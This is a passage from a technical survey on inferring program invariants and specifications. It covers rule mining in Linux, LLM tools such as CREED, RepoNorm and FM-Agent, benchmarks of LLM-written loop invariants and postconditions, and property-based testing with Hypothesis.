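For example, a Linux driver for a SCSI device, such as a disk, should call `scsi_host_alloc`, `scsi_add_host` and `scsi_scan_host`. Li and Zhou found 29 functions that contained the first two calls, and 27 of them also contained the third. The rule "a function with the first two calls also has the third" has a support of 27, the number of functions that follow it, and a confidence of 27/29, or 93%. By default, PR-Miner drops rules with a support below 15 or a confidence below 90%. It dropped the rule that any function with `scsi_add_host`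 also has the other two calls, because that rule's confidence was only 73%. Li and Zhou reported the two functions without `scsi_scan_host` to the Linux developers as bugs. The 93% rule scores only about 0.6 by Engler's formula, because only 29 functions contain the first two calls.

PR-Miner extracted 32,283 rules from 3 million lines of Linux in 42 seconds, more than any team would write down or read. Only 14% of the rules had just two elements. Li and Zhou inspected the 60 highest-ranked violations in Linux and found 16 bugs and 24 false alarms. The other 20 were functions that break a rule on purpose, such as one that takes a lock and leaves the caller to release it. These are also useful because they show that the caller has an obligation. In the database PostgreSQL, 6 of the top 60 violations were bugs and 45 were false alarms. The web server Apache had only seven violations, one of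 which was a bug.

Because a basket has no order, PR-Miner cannot tell whether `unlock` comes before or after `lock`. It also accepts a function if the required call appears on one path through it but not on another. Copying faulty code can also hide violations. If programmers had pasted the faulty SCSI code into two more functions, the confidence would have fallen to 27/31, or 87%, and PR-Miner would have dropped the rule and missed all four violations.

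### Rules about order

In *Mining Specifications* (2002), Ammons, Bodík and Larus looked for rules about the order of calls and expressed them as automata. An automaton is a diagram of states joined by arrows, where each arrow is labelled with a call. A sequence of calls is allowed if it follows the arrows from the start to the end. The automaton for a network server begins with `socket`, `bind` and `listen`. For each connection, it then loops through `accept`, any number of `read` and `write` calls, and `close`. It ends with a final `close`.

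Ammons and colleagues' miner, like Daikon, learns from recorded executions rather than the program's text. They argued that the text contains faulty paths and paths that never run alongside the correct ones, whereas a program that has passed some tests mostly behaves correctly when it runs. A rare bug shows up in few recordings, so the miner can remove the arrows in its state machine that the recordings seldom use.

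Ammons and colleagues tested this on programs for X11, a system for displaying windows. Its manual says that a program claiming the user's selection for copying and pasting must pass on the time of the event, such as a mouse click, that prompted the claim. The miner failed to find this rule when given recordings from all the programs at once, because there were few recordings and several broke the rule. They then added one program at a time. Whenever the current automaton rejected a recording, an expert decided whether the program or the automaton was wrong. The final automaton had six states and nine arrows and closely matched the manual. Of 16 programs, five broke the rule, but only two had bugs. The other three used the selection for a communication protocol of their own, which the manual did not mention. The tool reduced the expert's work, but the expert still had to examine all but four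 of the programs.

*Static Specification Mining Using Automata-Based Abstractions* (Shoham, Yahav and colleagues, 2007) describes a way to mine similar automata without running any code, since the internet holds far more code than anyone could set up and run. The hard part is working out which calls concern the same object. In their example, a Java program puts several network connections in a list, then opens, uses and closes each one. A coarse analysis lumps the calls together and gives an automaton that allows them in almost any order. A precise analysis comes close to the intended order but still allows a program to close a connection twice, because the same connection could in theory be in the list twice. To remove such errors, Shoham and colleagues combine automata from many programs, so their method also relies on common practice.

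### Asking a language model what the programmer assumed

Counting does not help when a belief appears in only one place. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) uses Engler's idea of beliefs but has a language model infer them. Its tool, CREED, gives the model one function and prompts it for what the function does, what its developer must have assumed, whether the assumption is reasonable, and when it would fail.

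One function in their examples logs a user in. It returns the same error for an unknown user and for a wrong password, so the developer presumably believed that an attacker couldn't tell these cases apart. But the function computes a hash (a scrambled version of the password) only when the user exists, and the extra time this takes can reveal which accounts are real. No template for pointers or paired calls would express the developer's belief.

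CREED correctly explained 39 of 50 recent security flaws, a recall of 0.78, which was ten percentage points higher than the best rival tool. It produced 7.9 reports for each flaw it found, compared with 11.3 for that rival. Some of the other reports may also describe real problems, so 7.9 is the most reports someone would need to read per real flaw. CREED analyzes only one function at a time, and that function's callers may already rule out the dangerous case. Its reports are therefore candidate preconditions that someone has to check against the callers.

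A rule can also come from a single bug fix. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) turns the fix for one bug into a rule and has language models search for similar bugs elsewhere. It also reports that models struggle to find real bugs accurately without such guidance.

### A rule together with its limits

An agent needs to know where a rule applies as well as what it is. In the Tiktoken case, the agent kept the surrogate repair on the old path and left it out of the new one. RepoNorm, built by He and colleagues, collects a project's norms before any task begins. It stores each norm as a rule, a scope (the files it governs), a condition that makes it apply, and an exception if there is one. It would record "For new tests, use pytest" as the rule "use pytest", the scope `tests/**`, the condition "when adding new tests" and no exception. Without the condition, an agent might rewrite every old test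 in pytest.

A language model extracts some norms from explicit sources such as documentation and configuration files, and a separate check tests whether the quoted text supports the rule, its scope and its condition. Other norms come from the code. For example, filters in the template library Jinja are functions that a template applies to a value. The `first` filter returns the first item of a list. If the list is empty, `first` and `random` both return an "undefined" value, which stands for a missing result and behaves as the user has configured it to. From these two filters, a model proposes the rule that any filter that reduces a sequence to a single value returns the configured undefined value when the sequence is empty.

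Two examples that suggested a rule are poor evidence for it, so RepoNorm runs a population check. A program, not the model, lists every function in the file that defines the filters. RepoNorm then inspects all of them, or a sample if there are too many, and labels each one as supporting the rule, contradicting it, irrelevant or unclear. In Jinja, `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` support the rule. `sum` and `join` contradict it, because `sum` returns its starting value, normally 0, and `join` returns an empty string. RepoNorm therefore narrows the rule to filters that select an item from their input, and checks it again.

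This rule would have scored poorly by majority count, because five of seven is 71%, below PR-Miner's limit, and Engler's formula gives about −1.6. `sum` and `join` would look like violations, though both are correct. The narrower rule also has a reason behind it, since an empty list has a natural sum but no first item. But narrowing is risky in general, because any rule fits perfectly if its scope leaves out every exception. RepoNorm allows one narrowing at this stage and one round of revision in the final check. It also does not count `min` and `max` as independent support, because they share a helper function.

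Someone adding a filter that picks the longest item from a list would need this rule. If the filter returned Python's `None` for an empty list, it would ignore the user's configuration, and the existing tests wouldn't catch the mistake because they were written before the filter existed.

### History and the final decision

RepoNorm searches the project's Git history only to answer a specific question about a candidate norm. For the Jinja rule, it can check whether the behaviour survived when the developers added asynchronous versions of the filters, which can wait for data without blocking other work. In the relevant change, the new version of `first` also returns the undefined value. RepoNorm doesn't count that change as evidence separate from the code it introduced. It never accepts or rejects a norm on history alone, which seems sensible given how long the obsolete checks on `GetFrame`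 survived.

RepoNorm accepts each candidate, rejects it or holds it for review. To accept one, it needs support in the current repository, complete checks and no unresolved conflict. It rejects a candidate only if current evidence contradicts the core of the rule, as it would for "`sum` returns an undefined value". If the scope is wrong or the evidence is unclear, it holds the candidate for review. By default, agents receive only accepted norms, in files arranged by the part of the repository they govern. RepoNorm also marks each norm as required, recommended or merely observed, and it marks the Jinja rule as observed.

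### How good the norms were

RepoNorm took about nine minutes on average to prepare each of 14 versions of the six projects, and accepted 1,990 norms in total. He et al. had GPT-6-Astra check a sample of 300 against the repositories, and it judged 258 correct, a precision of 86%. Two people independently rechecked 140 entries from this and a second sample. They agreed on 126, and the model had reached the same verdict on 114 of those.

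To measure recall, He and colleagues compiled 160 reference norms relevant to the 121 tasks, with help from language models but without looking at RepoNorm's output. The accepted norms fully covered 35 of the reference norms (22%) and partly covered another 28. When GPT-5.6 Sol accepted some of the candidates held for review, full coverage rose to 84 norms, but precision fell to 75%. Leaving those candidates out gives agents mostly correct rules but omits most of the ones they need.

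### What the norms changed

Three models then attempted all 121 tasks with and without the accepted norms. Each table cell gives the result without the norms, then the result with them. Compliance is the share of applicable norms that a patch met, averaged over tasks.

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution norms | 34%, 49% | 32%, 43% | 25%, 33% |
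| Behavioural norms | 96%, 96% | 95%, 94% | 88%, 90% |
| Norms missing from the task description | 52%, 61% | 50%, 56% | 43%, 50% |
| Tasks that passed all functional tests | 60%, 69% | 45%, 52% | 31%, 36% |
| Tasks that also met every norm | 4, 10 | 3, 6 | 1, 2 |

Contribution norms cover the work that accompanies a change, such as tests, documentation, changelog entries and style. Behavioural norms cover what the program does, including its public interface and its compatibility with existing uses.

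All three models showed clear gains on contribution norms and on norms missing from the task description. Agents with the norms also passed the functional tests more often, but the differences were not statistically significant. DeepSeek's came closest, with a p-value of 0.052 that rose to 0.575 after He and colleagues corrected for making 12 comparisons. Ordinary documentation generated by a tool called CodeWiki raised functional success by a similar amount for two of the models but did little for compliance with the norms. The agents used about a third more tokens with RepoNorm's norms than without them.

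The most informative result is the difference between the first two rows. Without help, the agents already met 88% to 96% of the behavioural norms but only 25% to 34% of the contribution norms. RepoNorm's main gains were on contribution norms, such as the changelog rule, which are not invariants. On the behavioural norms, which come closest to invariants, the change ranged from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of three, and every confidence interval included zero. The study therefore provides no evidence that inferred rules help with invariants, though it doesn't show that they are useless, because the agents had little room to improve.

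These results also don't show that agents respect 90% of a program's unwritten invariants. The task descriptions stated the norm in 354 of the 1,024 cases where a norm applied to a task, and He and colleagues do not report compliance separately for the behavioural norms that were left out. The annotators looked for norms only in the repository, so their list could not include conditions that show only in run-time values or that only the maintainers know. Occasional failures to meet a behavioural norm, such as the Tiktoken omission, also add up. If a change touches five behavioural norms and the agent has a 95% chance of meeting each, it will break at least one about 23% of the time, assuming the failures are independent.

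The three models were small, inexpensive versions rather than frontier models, and unaided they solved between 31% and 60% of the tasks. A stronger model might read the contribution guide without prompting, which would shrink RepoNorm's advantage, or it might make better use of the norms it receives. It might also break fewer behavioural norms, though harder tasks in larger projects could offset that. The experiments covered only six fairly small Python projects and ran each task once per model and condition, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

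## How well do language models infer specifications from code?

Most of the rules in the previous section were English sentences or patterns of calls, and somebody had to check whether each one was true. If a language model instead writes a precondition or postcondition as a formula or a line of code, another program can do some of that checking.

### Propose, check, repair

Most systems that infer specifications with a language model run the same loop. The model reads the code and proposes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. Then either a verifier tries to prove that each condition holds for every possible input, or a test run checks it on only the inputs somebody chose. The system deletes the conditions that fail, or sends the errors back to the model for another attempt, until everything passes or the attempts run out. Oca, which Arvan and colleagues built to check a model's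 conditions against a project's tests, only deletes the conditions that fail.

Repairing a specification that fails verification usually works better than deleting conditions from it. Deletion can remove a false condition but cannot supply a missing one. *Beyond Basic Specifications?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 49 short C programs, with five runs per program. GPT-5 wrote specifications that satisfied the verifier for 32 programs with deletion and 39 with repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 42 with deletion and 47 with repair. Repair took about 1.6 times as long as deletion for GPT-5 and 2.3 times as long for Gemini.

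A verifier's approval also depends on its assumptions. The specification language for C lets a model write axioms, which the verifier accepts without proof. A false axiom can make other false conditions provable, so somebody has to check the axioms separately.

### One loop, checked by hand

Loops are the hard part because a verifier cannot try every possible number of repetitions, so it needs a loop invariant, like the one for `total`. The function below raises `base` to the power `exp`, a whole number that is at least 0. It is a Python version of an example in *Hybrid Mechanical and Agentic Specification Inference* (Grieskamp, Zhang and Kashyap, 2026). The original is in Move, a language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

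```python
def pow(base, exp):
    result = 1
    i = 0
    while i < exp:
        result = result * base
        i = i + 1
    return result
```

The postcondition is that `result` equals base^exp. To prove it from a loop invariant, a verifier has to establish three things:

- Entry: the invariant is true when execution first reaches the loop.
- Preservation: if the invariant is true and the loop runs once more, it is still true afterwards.
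- Exit: when the loop stops, the invariant is strong enough to imply the postcondition.

The invariant "`i` is at most `exp`, and `result` equals base^i" holds at entry because `i` is 0 and `result` is 1, which is base^0. Each iteration preserves it. The body runs only if `i` is less than `exp`, so `i` can increase by one without exceeding `exp`. The body also multiplies `result` by `base`, which turns base^i into base^(i+1) and matches the new value of `i`. At exit, `i` is no longer less than `exp`, but by the invariant it is at most `exp`, so `i` equals `exp` and `result` equals base^exp.

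Each half of this invariant fails without the other.

| Proposed invariant | Entry | Preservation | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i` ≤ `exp` | holds | holds | fails, because it leaves `result` open |
| `result` = base^i | holds | holds | fails, because `i` might exceed `exp` |
| `result` = base^exp | fails, because `result` starts at 1 | fails | holds |
| `i` ≤ `exp` and `result` = base^i | holds | holds | holds |

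A verifier can also reject a condition that is true. If `base` is 2, `result` takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so it is never 6, and testing would not reject the condition "`result` is not 6". But a verifier checks that the condition is preserved from every value that satisfies it, including 3, which doubles to 6. The condition passes only if the model adds another, such as that `result` is a power of 2. A failed test on a valid input therefore shows that a condition is false, whereas a failed proof may mean only that the model left out a condition the proof needs.

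Preservation was the hardest of the three requirements for older models. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) asked GPT-4o for a separate condition to meet each requirement. It succeeded 45% of the time for entry, 40% for exit and 15% for preservation. When the prompt included instructions and solved examples, it found a full invariant for 78% of 210 problems. It repaired at most 16% of failed invariants when given the verifier's feedback. The repair results of Chen and colleagues suggest that newer models use such feedback much better, though the two studies used different problems and verifiers.

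These benchmarks also supply target assertions, which most repositories lack. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun et al., 2025), for example, judges a proposed invariant by whether it helps prove a target assertion, and its 866 test problems come with that assertion. When a rule is unwritten, the model must propose the postcondition too, so a proof shows only that the model's proposals are consistent with the code and each other.

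### True and useless, true and strong

A specification is sound if it is true of the code, and complete if it also excludes faulty versions of the code. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) illustrates the difference with a function that returns the largest number in a list. For the list 5, 2, 10, the correct function returns 10. One mutant, or faulty version, returns the smallest number (2), another returns the first number (5), and a third returns the sum (17). All four postconditions in the table are true of the correct function.

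| Postcondition | Smallest: 2 | First: 5 | Sum: 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is a whole number | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The result is in the list | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| The result is in the list and at least as large as every number in it | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The conditions in the top and bottom rows are both sound, but only the bottom one is complete. Completeness is usually measured by the share of mutants that a specification rejects, which is 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 from top to bottom. The top condition is useless because an agent that inferred only that condition could replace "largest" with "smallest" and still pass its own check.

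The score depends on which mutants are used. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) compared it with human judgement on 20 specifications. The 8 that people considered complete rejected 91% of mutants on average, and the 12 considered incomplete still rejected 77%. So a score of about 0.8 is weak evidence of completeness, because a specification can reject most mutants and still omit an important condition.

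Le-Cong and colleagues also found that a model can do well on one of the two properties and poorly on the other. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the models they tested on 700 Java programs, wrote specifications that passed the verifier for only 16.6% of the programs, but its specifications rejected about 90% of the mutants. Models of that generation rarely wrote a specification that a verifier could prove, and loops caused the most trouble.

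### The first results, in 2023

Pei and colleagues (2023) trained language models on the conditions that Daikon reports, so that a model could predict such conditions from source code without running the program. According to Grieskamp and colleagues, the predictions were about as good as conditions inferred by running the program. But a model that predicted Daikon's output perfectly would also predict the conditions that Daikon reports only because they happened to hold in the runs it observed.

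In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) gave models the English descriptions of 164 short Python functions and asked for a postcondition as a single line of code. A postcondition counted as correct if the reference solution satisfied it on every test in a large set. In ten attempts per function, GPT-4 produced at least one correct postcondition for 158 functions, or 96%.

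Writing postconditions strong enough to reject faulty code was harder than writing correct ones. When the prompt asked for a simple postcondition covering one aspect of the function, 77% of GPT-4's postconditions were correct, and the correct ones rejected 52% of faulty versions on average. When it asked for a full postcondition, 63% were correct, and those rejected 85% on average. Endres and colleagues also sorted 900 of the simple postconditions by type. Almost half checked the type of the result, such as "the result is an integer", and postconditions with such checks rejected only 27% of faulty versions. Those that equated part of the result with a calculated value rejected 89% but made up only 17.5% of the total.

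Across all the models, showing the reference code along with the description did not make the postconditions significantly more correct. Postconditions written with the code rejected about 5% more faulty versions on average, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The gain apparently came from postconditions that repeated the code's calculation. Such postconditions are poor at finding errors because a copy of a wrong calculation agrees with the original.

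Endres and colleagues then tried the method on 525 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with the code before and after each fix. The models' postconditions caught 64 of them, meaning that the fixed code satisfied the postcondition and the faulty code violated it. *SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) extended the approach so that postconditions can compare values from before and after a call. For example, a method whose documentation says it "consumes" a quoted string must move the reading position forward. In one real bug, such a method returned the right text but left the position unchanged, so a check on the result alone would have missed it.

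With this change, GPT-5.5 caught 233 of 726 Defects4J bugs, or 32%, and GPT-4o caught 88. Defects4J is an old public collection, so models may have seen the fixes in training. On 29 more recent bugs, GPT-5.5 caught only 4. At the 32% rate it would have caught about nine, though 29 bugs are too few for a firm comparison.

### Recent benchmarks of formal specifications

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, set a stricter task. They gave six models the descriptions and reference solutions for 164 short Python functions of the same kind and asked for a full specification of each in Rocq, a system for computer-checked mathematical proofs. Another model then had to prove that each specification accepts every correct example, about 756 per function. It also looked for proofs that the specification accepts any of ten wrong outputs.

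| Model | Specification compiled | Passed all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 of 164 | 46 (28%) |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 25 (15%) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 24 (15%) |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 7 (4%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 3 (2%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 2 (1%) |

These low scores partly reflect the prover's ability. Experts also wrote a specification for each function by hand, and the best prover, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, completed the proofs for only 50 of those 164 specifications. Gemini's own score of 46 is close to that. A failure may mean that the specification is wrong or only that the proof was too hard. The check on wrong outputs may also be too lenient, since it eliminated no specifications. The prover attempted a proof only if it first judged that the specification accepted the wrong output, so its misjudgements went unnoticed.

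Prasetya and colleagues gave 24 models English descriptions of 40 new tasks and asked for full preconditions and postconditions as Python functions. They compared these with their own conditions by running both on a set of tests, not by proof. No model solved every task, and postconditions were harder than preconditions. No model solved the task of returning the string with the longest "stutter", a run of the same letter. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 came close, but their conditions also counted repeated digits.

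Prasetya and colleagues first wrote tests by hand that ran every branch of every reference program. They then added automatically generated tests, which showed that 32 of Claude 3.7's accepted postconditions (9.6%) were wrong. An agent that checks its inferred conditions against a project's existing tests will probably accept a larger share of wrong ones, since few projects test every branch.

### Calculating part of the specification

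The strongest recent results come from Grieskamp and colleagues, who combined a coding agent with a mechanical calculation of weakest preconditions. A weakest precondition is the least demanding condition that guarantees a given result. For example, if a line sets `y` to `x + 1` and `y` must be greater than 1 afterwards, replacing `y` with `x + 1` gives `x + 1 > 1`, so `x` must be greater than 0 beforehand. Repeating this step from a function's last line back to its first shows exactly when the function fails and what it returns. The calculation can't get past a loop without an invariant, which the agent supplies.

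One of their examples moves money between two accounts. In Python it would look like this:

```python
def transfer(balances, sender, receiver, amount):
    balances[sender] = balances[sender] - amount
    balances[receiver] = balances[receiver] + amount
```

For the original Move function, the calculation shows that the function stops with an error if either account has no balance record, if the sender has too little money, or if the receiver's balance would exceed the largest number that fits. It also gives a separate case for transfers to oneself, which leave the balance unchanged. If an agent tidied the function to read both balances first, calculate the new values and then write both, every test with two different accounts would still pass. But a user who transferred 10 to their own account would gain 10, because the second write would replace the first. The original code follows the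 rule that a transfer to oneself changes nothing, but no line states it, and the calculation makes it explicit.

Grieskamp and colleagues tested 26 functions, 24 of them from the public code of the Aptos blockchain. Nobody had published specifications for these, so a model could not have memorised them. The agent worked without the calculation, had to start with it, or could use it as an optional tool. It ran either GPT-5.6 Sol or the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, four times per function in each setup. After each run, the Move Prover (the language's verifier) tested the specification against six mutants the agent had never seen. The table shows how many specifications out of 104 rejected all six.

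| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 103 | 97 |
| Calculation compulsory | 98 | 97 |
| Calculation optional | 98 | 98 |

The calculation therefore did not make the specifications more complete, but it reduced the average cost by 11% to 21%. All of the saving came from functions with no loop that needs an invariant, where the cost fell by 40% to 64%. For the other functions, the cost rose by 9% to 22%, because the agent still had to find the invariant and had more text to read.

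All 624 specifications passed the verifier, but only 591 rejected all six mutants. In most of the failures, the proved specification omitted something important. For example, one function rearranges a list in place so that certain items come first. If small numbers have to come first, 3, 8, 1 could become 3, 1, 8. A faulty version that overwrites the 8 instead of swapping it gives 3, 1, 1, which still has the small numbers first. The incomplete specifications did not require the result to contain the same items as the original. Sol failed on this function in 3 of 12 runs and Terra in 10.

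On two other functions, whose loops can exit early, only the agents with the calculation tool failed. They accepted the calculated specification as soon as it passed the verifier, although it missed a fault on the early exit. The agents without the tool had to work out the specification themselves and found the fault.

These scores are far above those of earlier studies. The models are newer, but the task was also easier in some ways. The agent could run the verifier repeatedly and received finished specifications for every function its target called. Move also restricts how programs can share data, which makes the calculation simpler than it would be in C or Python. The six mutants per function, chosen by the people who built the tool, can also miss gaps in a specification.

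A more basic limitation is that the mutants are made by changing the existing code, so the score treats that code as correct. If `transfer` already contained a mistake, a specification with a perfect score would include it.

### When the code itself is wrong

The loop of proposing and checking makes this worse. Suppose a function has a bug and the model correctly states what the function ought to do. The verifier rejects the statement because it is false of the code. The system then deletes it or asks the model to change it, until the specification describes the bug. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote. The compiler's function `from_keyword` decides whether a word is one of C's reserved keywords. To save time, it rejects any word that does not start with one of 16 letters, so it wrongly rejects `nullptr`, a keyword in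 the newest C standard.

When Ding and colleagues asked Claude Code for a specification based only on this function, it included the rule that a word with any other first letter is not a keyword. Checking the function against that specification cannot reveal the bug. Their system, FM-Agent, instead starts with the functions that call `from_keyword`, and it produced the postcondition that the function recognises the keywords of every C standard from C89 to C23.

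FM-Agent writes specifications in English, working down from the functions that nothing else calls. For each function, it also writes down what that function expects from the ones it calls. The arguments a caller passes suggest the precondition, and what the caller does with the result suggests the postcondition. A function with several callers must accept what any of them passes and provide what all of them need. FM-Agent combines these expectations with the function's own code and with background documents, such as the C standard. The mention of C23 probably came from such documents, because a caller that only checks whether a word is a keyword contains no list of keywords.

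To check a function, FM-Agent follows Hoare logic, a method from 1969 that reasons from what is true before a piece of code to what is true after it. Here a language model does this reasoning in English instead of formulas. For `from_keyword`, the steps are roughly these:

1. Before the code runs, `s` is a non-empty string.
2. After the first line, `first` is the first letter of `s`.
3. Inside the early exit, `first` is not one of the 16 letters, and the function returns "not a keyword".
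4. The specification allows that answer only if `s` is not a keyword, and nothing in step 3 guarantees this.

FM-Agent then flags a possible bug at that line. For a loop, the model first states what should be true after the loop ends, then looks for an invariant that justifies that statement. This reasoning is not a proof, and the model can make a mistake at any step. Another part of FM-Agent therefore tries up to ten times to write an input for the whole program that triggers the bug, and FM-Agent reports the bug only if one works. For `nullptr`, a four-line C program triggered the bug.

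Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four systems that coding agents had written.

| System | Lines of code | New bugs |
|---|---|---|
| CCC, a C compiler | 143,000 | 339 |
| VibeTensor, a machine-learning library | 108,000 | 141 |
| VibeOS, an operating system (kernel only) | 15,000 | 23 |
| Bespoke OLAP, a set of database query engines | 11,000 | 19 |

Of the compiler's bugs, 111 produced wrong code in its internal representation of the program, and 14 made it crash or hang. In VibeOS, a function that tests a network connection always failed if the time limit was under 10 milliseconds, because a division rounded the number of attempts down to zero. One database bug cut off a number's decimals instead of rounding it. The developers had already tested the compiler, the library and the database, comparing results with an established system for two of the three.

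FM-Agent found 522 bugs, which shows that its method can recover much of what code is supposed to do. Its accuracy is unclear because Ding and colleagues do not report how many suspected bugs it failed to confirm or how many real ones it missed. FM-Agent could check the compiler's output against GCC's and the database's against DuckDB's. Where no established program exists for comparison, it checks the output against its own specification, so a mistake in that specification can lead it to report correct behaviour as a bug.

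Ding and colleagues also tested a reduced version of their design on the compiler, and it found 57 bugs instead of 339. The reduced version inferred specifications only from each function's own code, but it also skipped the step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from using the callers.

The full run took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens, or roughly 400,000 tokens per function, which is far too much to repeat for every edit. FM-Agent therefore has a mode for changes, which reads the goal of a change from the prompt or the commit message (the programmer's note attached to the change) and updates the specifications that the goal affects. It then rechecks the changed functions and any function that calls one whose specification has changed. This is close to what an agent would need before an edit is accepted, but Ding and colleagues report no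 experiment on this mode.

### Where intent can come from

Callers are better evidence of intent than the function's own code, though they can also be wrong. The four callers that kept checking `GetFrame` for a failure that could no longer happen would have misled FM-Agent too. A library's callers are mostly in other people's programs, and for a function without callers, FM-Agent has only the code and the background documents.

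A model can also infer intent from names, documentation and history. A name such as `from_keyword` indicates what the function is for, even if its code does something else. Documentation often describes intent more directly, but it can be out of date. Zhang and colleagues handle this well. Their system lets the model repair a postcondition from the documentation only if it does not compile. If it compiles but the code violates it, the system reports the disagreement without changing the postcondition, because a repair could hide a real bug. The developer then decides whether the code, the postcondition or the documentation is wrong.

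Language models also raise false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues generated postconditions for 500 randomly chosen methods that the corresponding bug fixes had not changed, 94 conflicted with the code. An agent that asked about each conflict would interrupt its user for almost one method in five. If it didn't ask, it would follow the code even where the code is wrong.

A specification of the new code would not have helped the agent that added the windows option to Tiktoken. It would have accurately recorded that text with surrogates causes an error. The new code had no callers yet, so the agent could have learned only from the older code and its history that this behavior was wrong.

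## How does property-based testing check an inferred invariant?

Property-based testing tries to disprove an inferred invariant. A programmer or an agent writes the invariant once as a general condition, and a library searches generated inputs for one that violates it. An invariant needs such an attempt to disprove it whether it was inferred with Daikon, by counting or with a language model. Few projects use a verifier, and existing tests cover few inputs. Property-based testing checks more inputs than those tests, but it doesn't prove the invariant as a verifier can.

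Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the idea as a formula. A property-based test of a function f approximates the statement

for every x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

A property-based test checks a property, which is a condition on an input and its output. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so the test samples them. A generator draws inputs, ideally only ones that satisfy the precondition, and an oracle checks whether the property holds for each. An inferred precondition therefore goes into the generator, and an inferred postcondition goes into the oracle. A mistake in either can cause a false alarm or hide a fault.

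### From QuickCheck to Hypothesis

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented the Haskell tool that made property-based testing popular. One of its first examples is a function that reverses a list. Reversing two joined lists should give the second list reversed, followed by the first list reversed. The programmer writes this condition as a function that takes two lists and returns true or false, and QuickCheck runs it on 100 random pairs, which Claessen and Hughes call "a rather arbitrary number". When they wrote the condition with the two halves in the wrong order, QuickCheck found a counterexample on the first try, the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

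Many conditions hold only for some inputs. For example, inserting a number into a list should give a sorted list only if the original list was sorted. QuickCheck can draw random lists and discard the unsorted ones. In one run, all 100 tests passed, but 49 of the lists were empty, 32 had one element and only 19 had more. Longer lists were rare because they are less likely to be sorted by chance. Five different numbers are in order only once in 120 draws on average. Claessen and Hughes point out that it is easy to write a faulty insertion that works for lists of up to one element. They recommend a generator that produces only sorted lists, so that the test discards nothing.

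Hypothesis brought the method to Python. It provides generators, called strategies, for numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, and programmers combine these strategies to generate more complicated inputs. By default it draws 100 inputs per test. When an input fails, Hypothesis shrinks it by trying simpler versions and keeping any that still fail, until it can't find a simpler failing input.

### Cutting a dictionary into chunks

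Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, describe a fault that such a test exposed in `aws-lambda-powertools`, a library for programs that run in Amazon's cloud. The function `slice_dictionary` should split a dictionary, which stores values under keys, into chunks of a given size. Slightly shortened, it looked like this:

```python
def slice_dictionary(data, chunk_size):
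    for _ in range(0, len(data), chunk_size):
        yield {key: data[key] for key in islice(data, chunk_size)}
```

The loop runs once per chunk, and `yield` passes each chunk to the caller. If the function works, putting the chunks back together should give the original dictionary. This is the test, also simplified:

```python
@given(
    data=st.dictionaries(st.text(min_size=1), st.integers()),
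    chunk_size=st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=20),
)
def test_chunks_recombine(data, chunk_size):
    rebuilt = {}
    for chunk in slice_dictionary(data, chunk_size):
        rebuilt.update(chunk)
    assert rebuilt == data
```

The lines under `@given` are the generator. They tell Hypothesis to draw a dictionary with text keys and whole-number values, and a chunk size from 1 to 20. The last line is the oracle, which raises an error if the rebuilt dictionary differs from the original.

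Hypothesis found that the test failed on a dictionary with the keys `0` and `00` and a chunk size of 1. Both chunks contained only the key `0`, because `islice` starts from the first key each time the loop repeats, which makes every chunk a copy of the first. The developers accepted a fix that creates a single iterator before the loop, so each chunk starts where the previous one ended.

The fault appears whenever the dictionary has more entries than fit into one chunk, so a test with three entries and a chunk size of 10 would pass. Suppose the first failure had five entries and a chunk size of 2. Hypothesis could shrink it by removing entries one at a time until three remained, since two entries would fit in one chunk and pass. It could then lower the chunk size to 1 and remove one more entry. The result, two entries and a chunk size of 1, is the smallest case that fails, and it is much easier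 to understand than a dictionary of 80 random keys.

This property is true but incomplete. A version that returned the whole dictionary as one chunk would pass, and so would one whose chunks overlap. To exclude both, the test could also check that no chunk has more than `chunk_size` entries and that the chunk sizes add up to the size of the dictionary.

### The usual kinds of property

Thinking of a general condition from scratch is hard, so testers look for a few common forms. The prompt that Maaz and colleagues gave their agent lists most of the forms below.

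| Kind of property | What the test checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on one output | Each result satisfies a rule | Filtering a list never makes it longer |
| Round trip | Undoing an operation restores the input | Recombined chunks equal the original dictionary |
| Reference implementation | Two independent ways to calculate a result agree | A PyTorch function matches its NumPy equivalent |
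| Relation between outputs (metamorphic) | Results for related inputs are related in a known way | sin(π − x) equals sin(x) |
| No crash | Valid input never causes an unexpected error | A parser accepts any well-formed file |

Checking a relation between outputs is useful when nobody knows the right output for a single input. For example, nobody can easily say what a language model should reply to a prompt, but the reply should not depend on which other requests the server is handling at the same time. Naziri and colleagues report tests of this kind.

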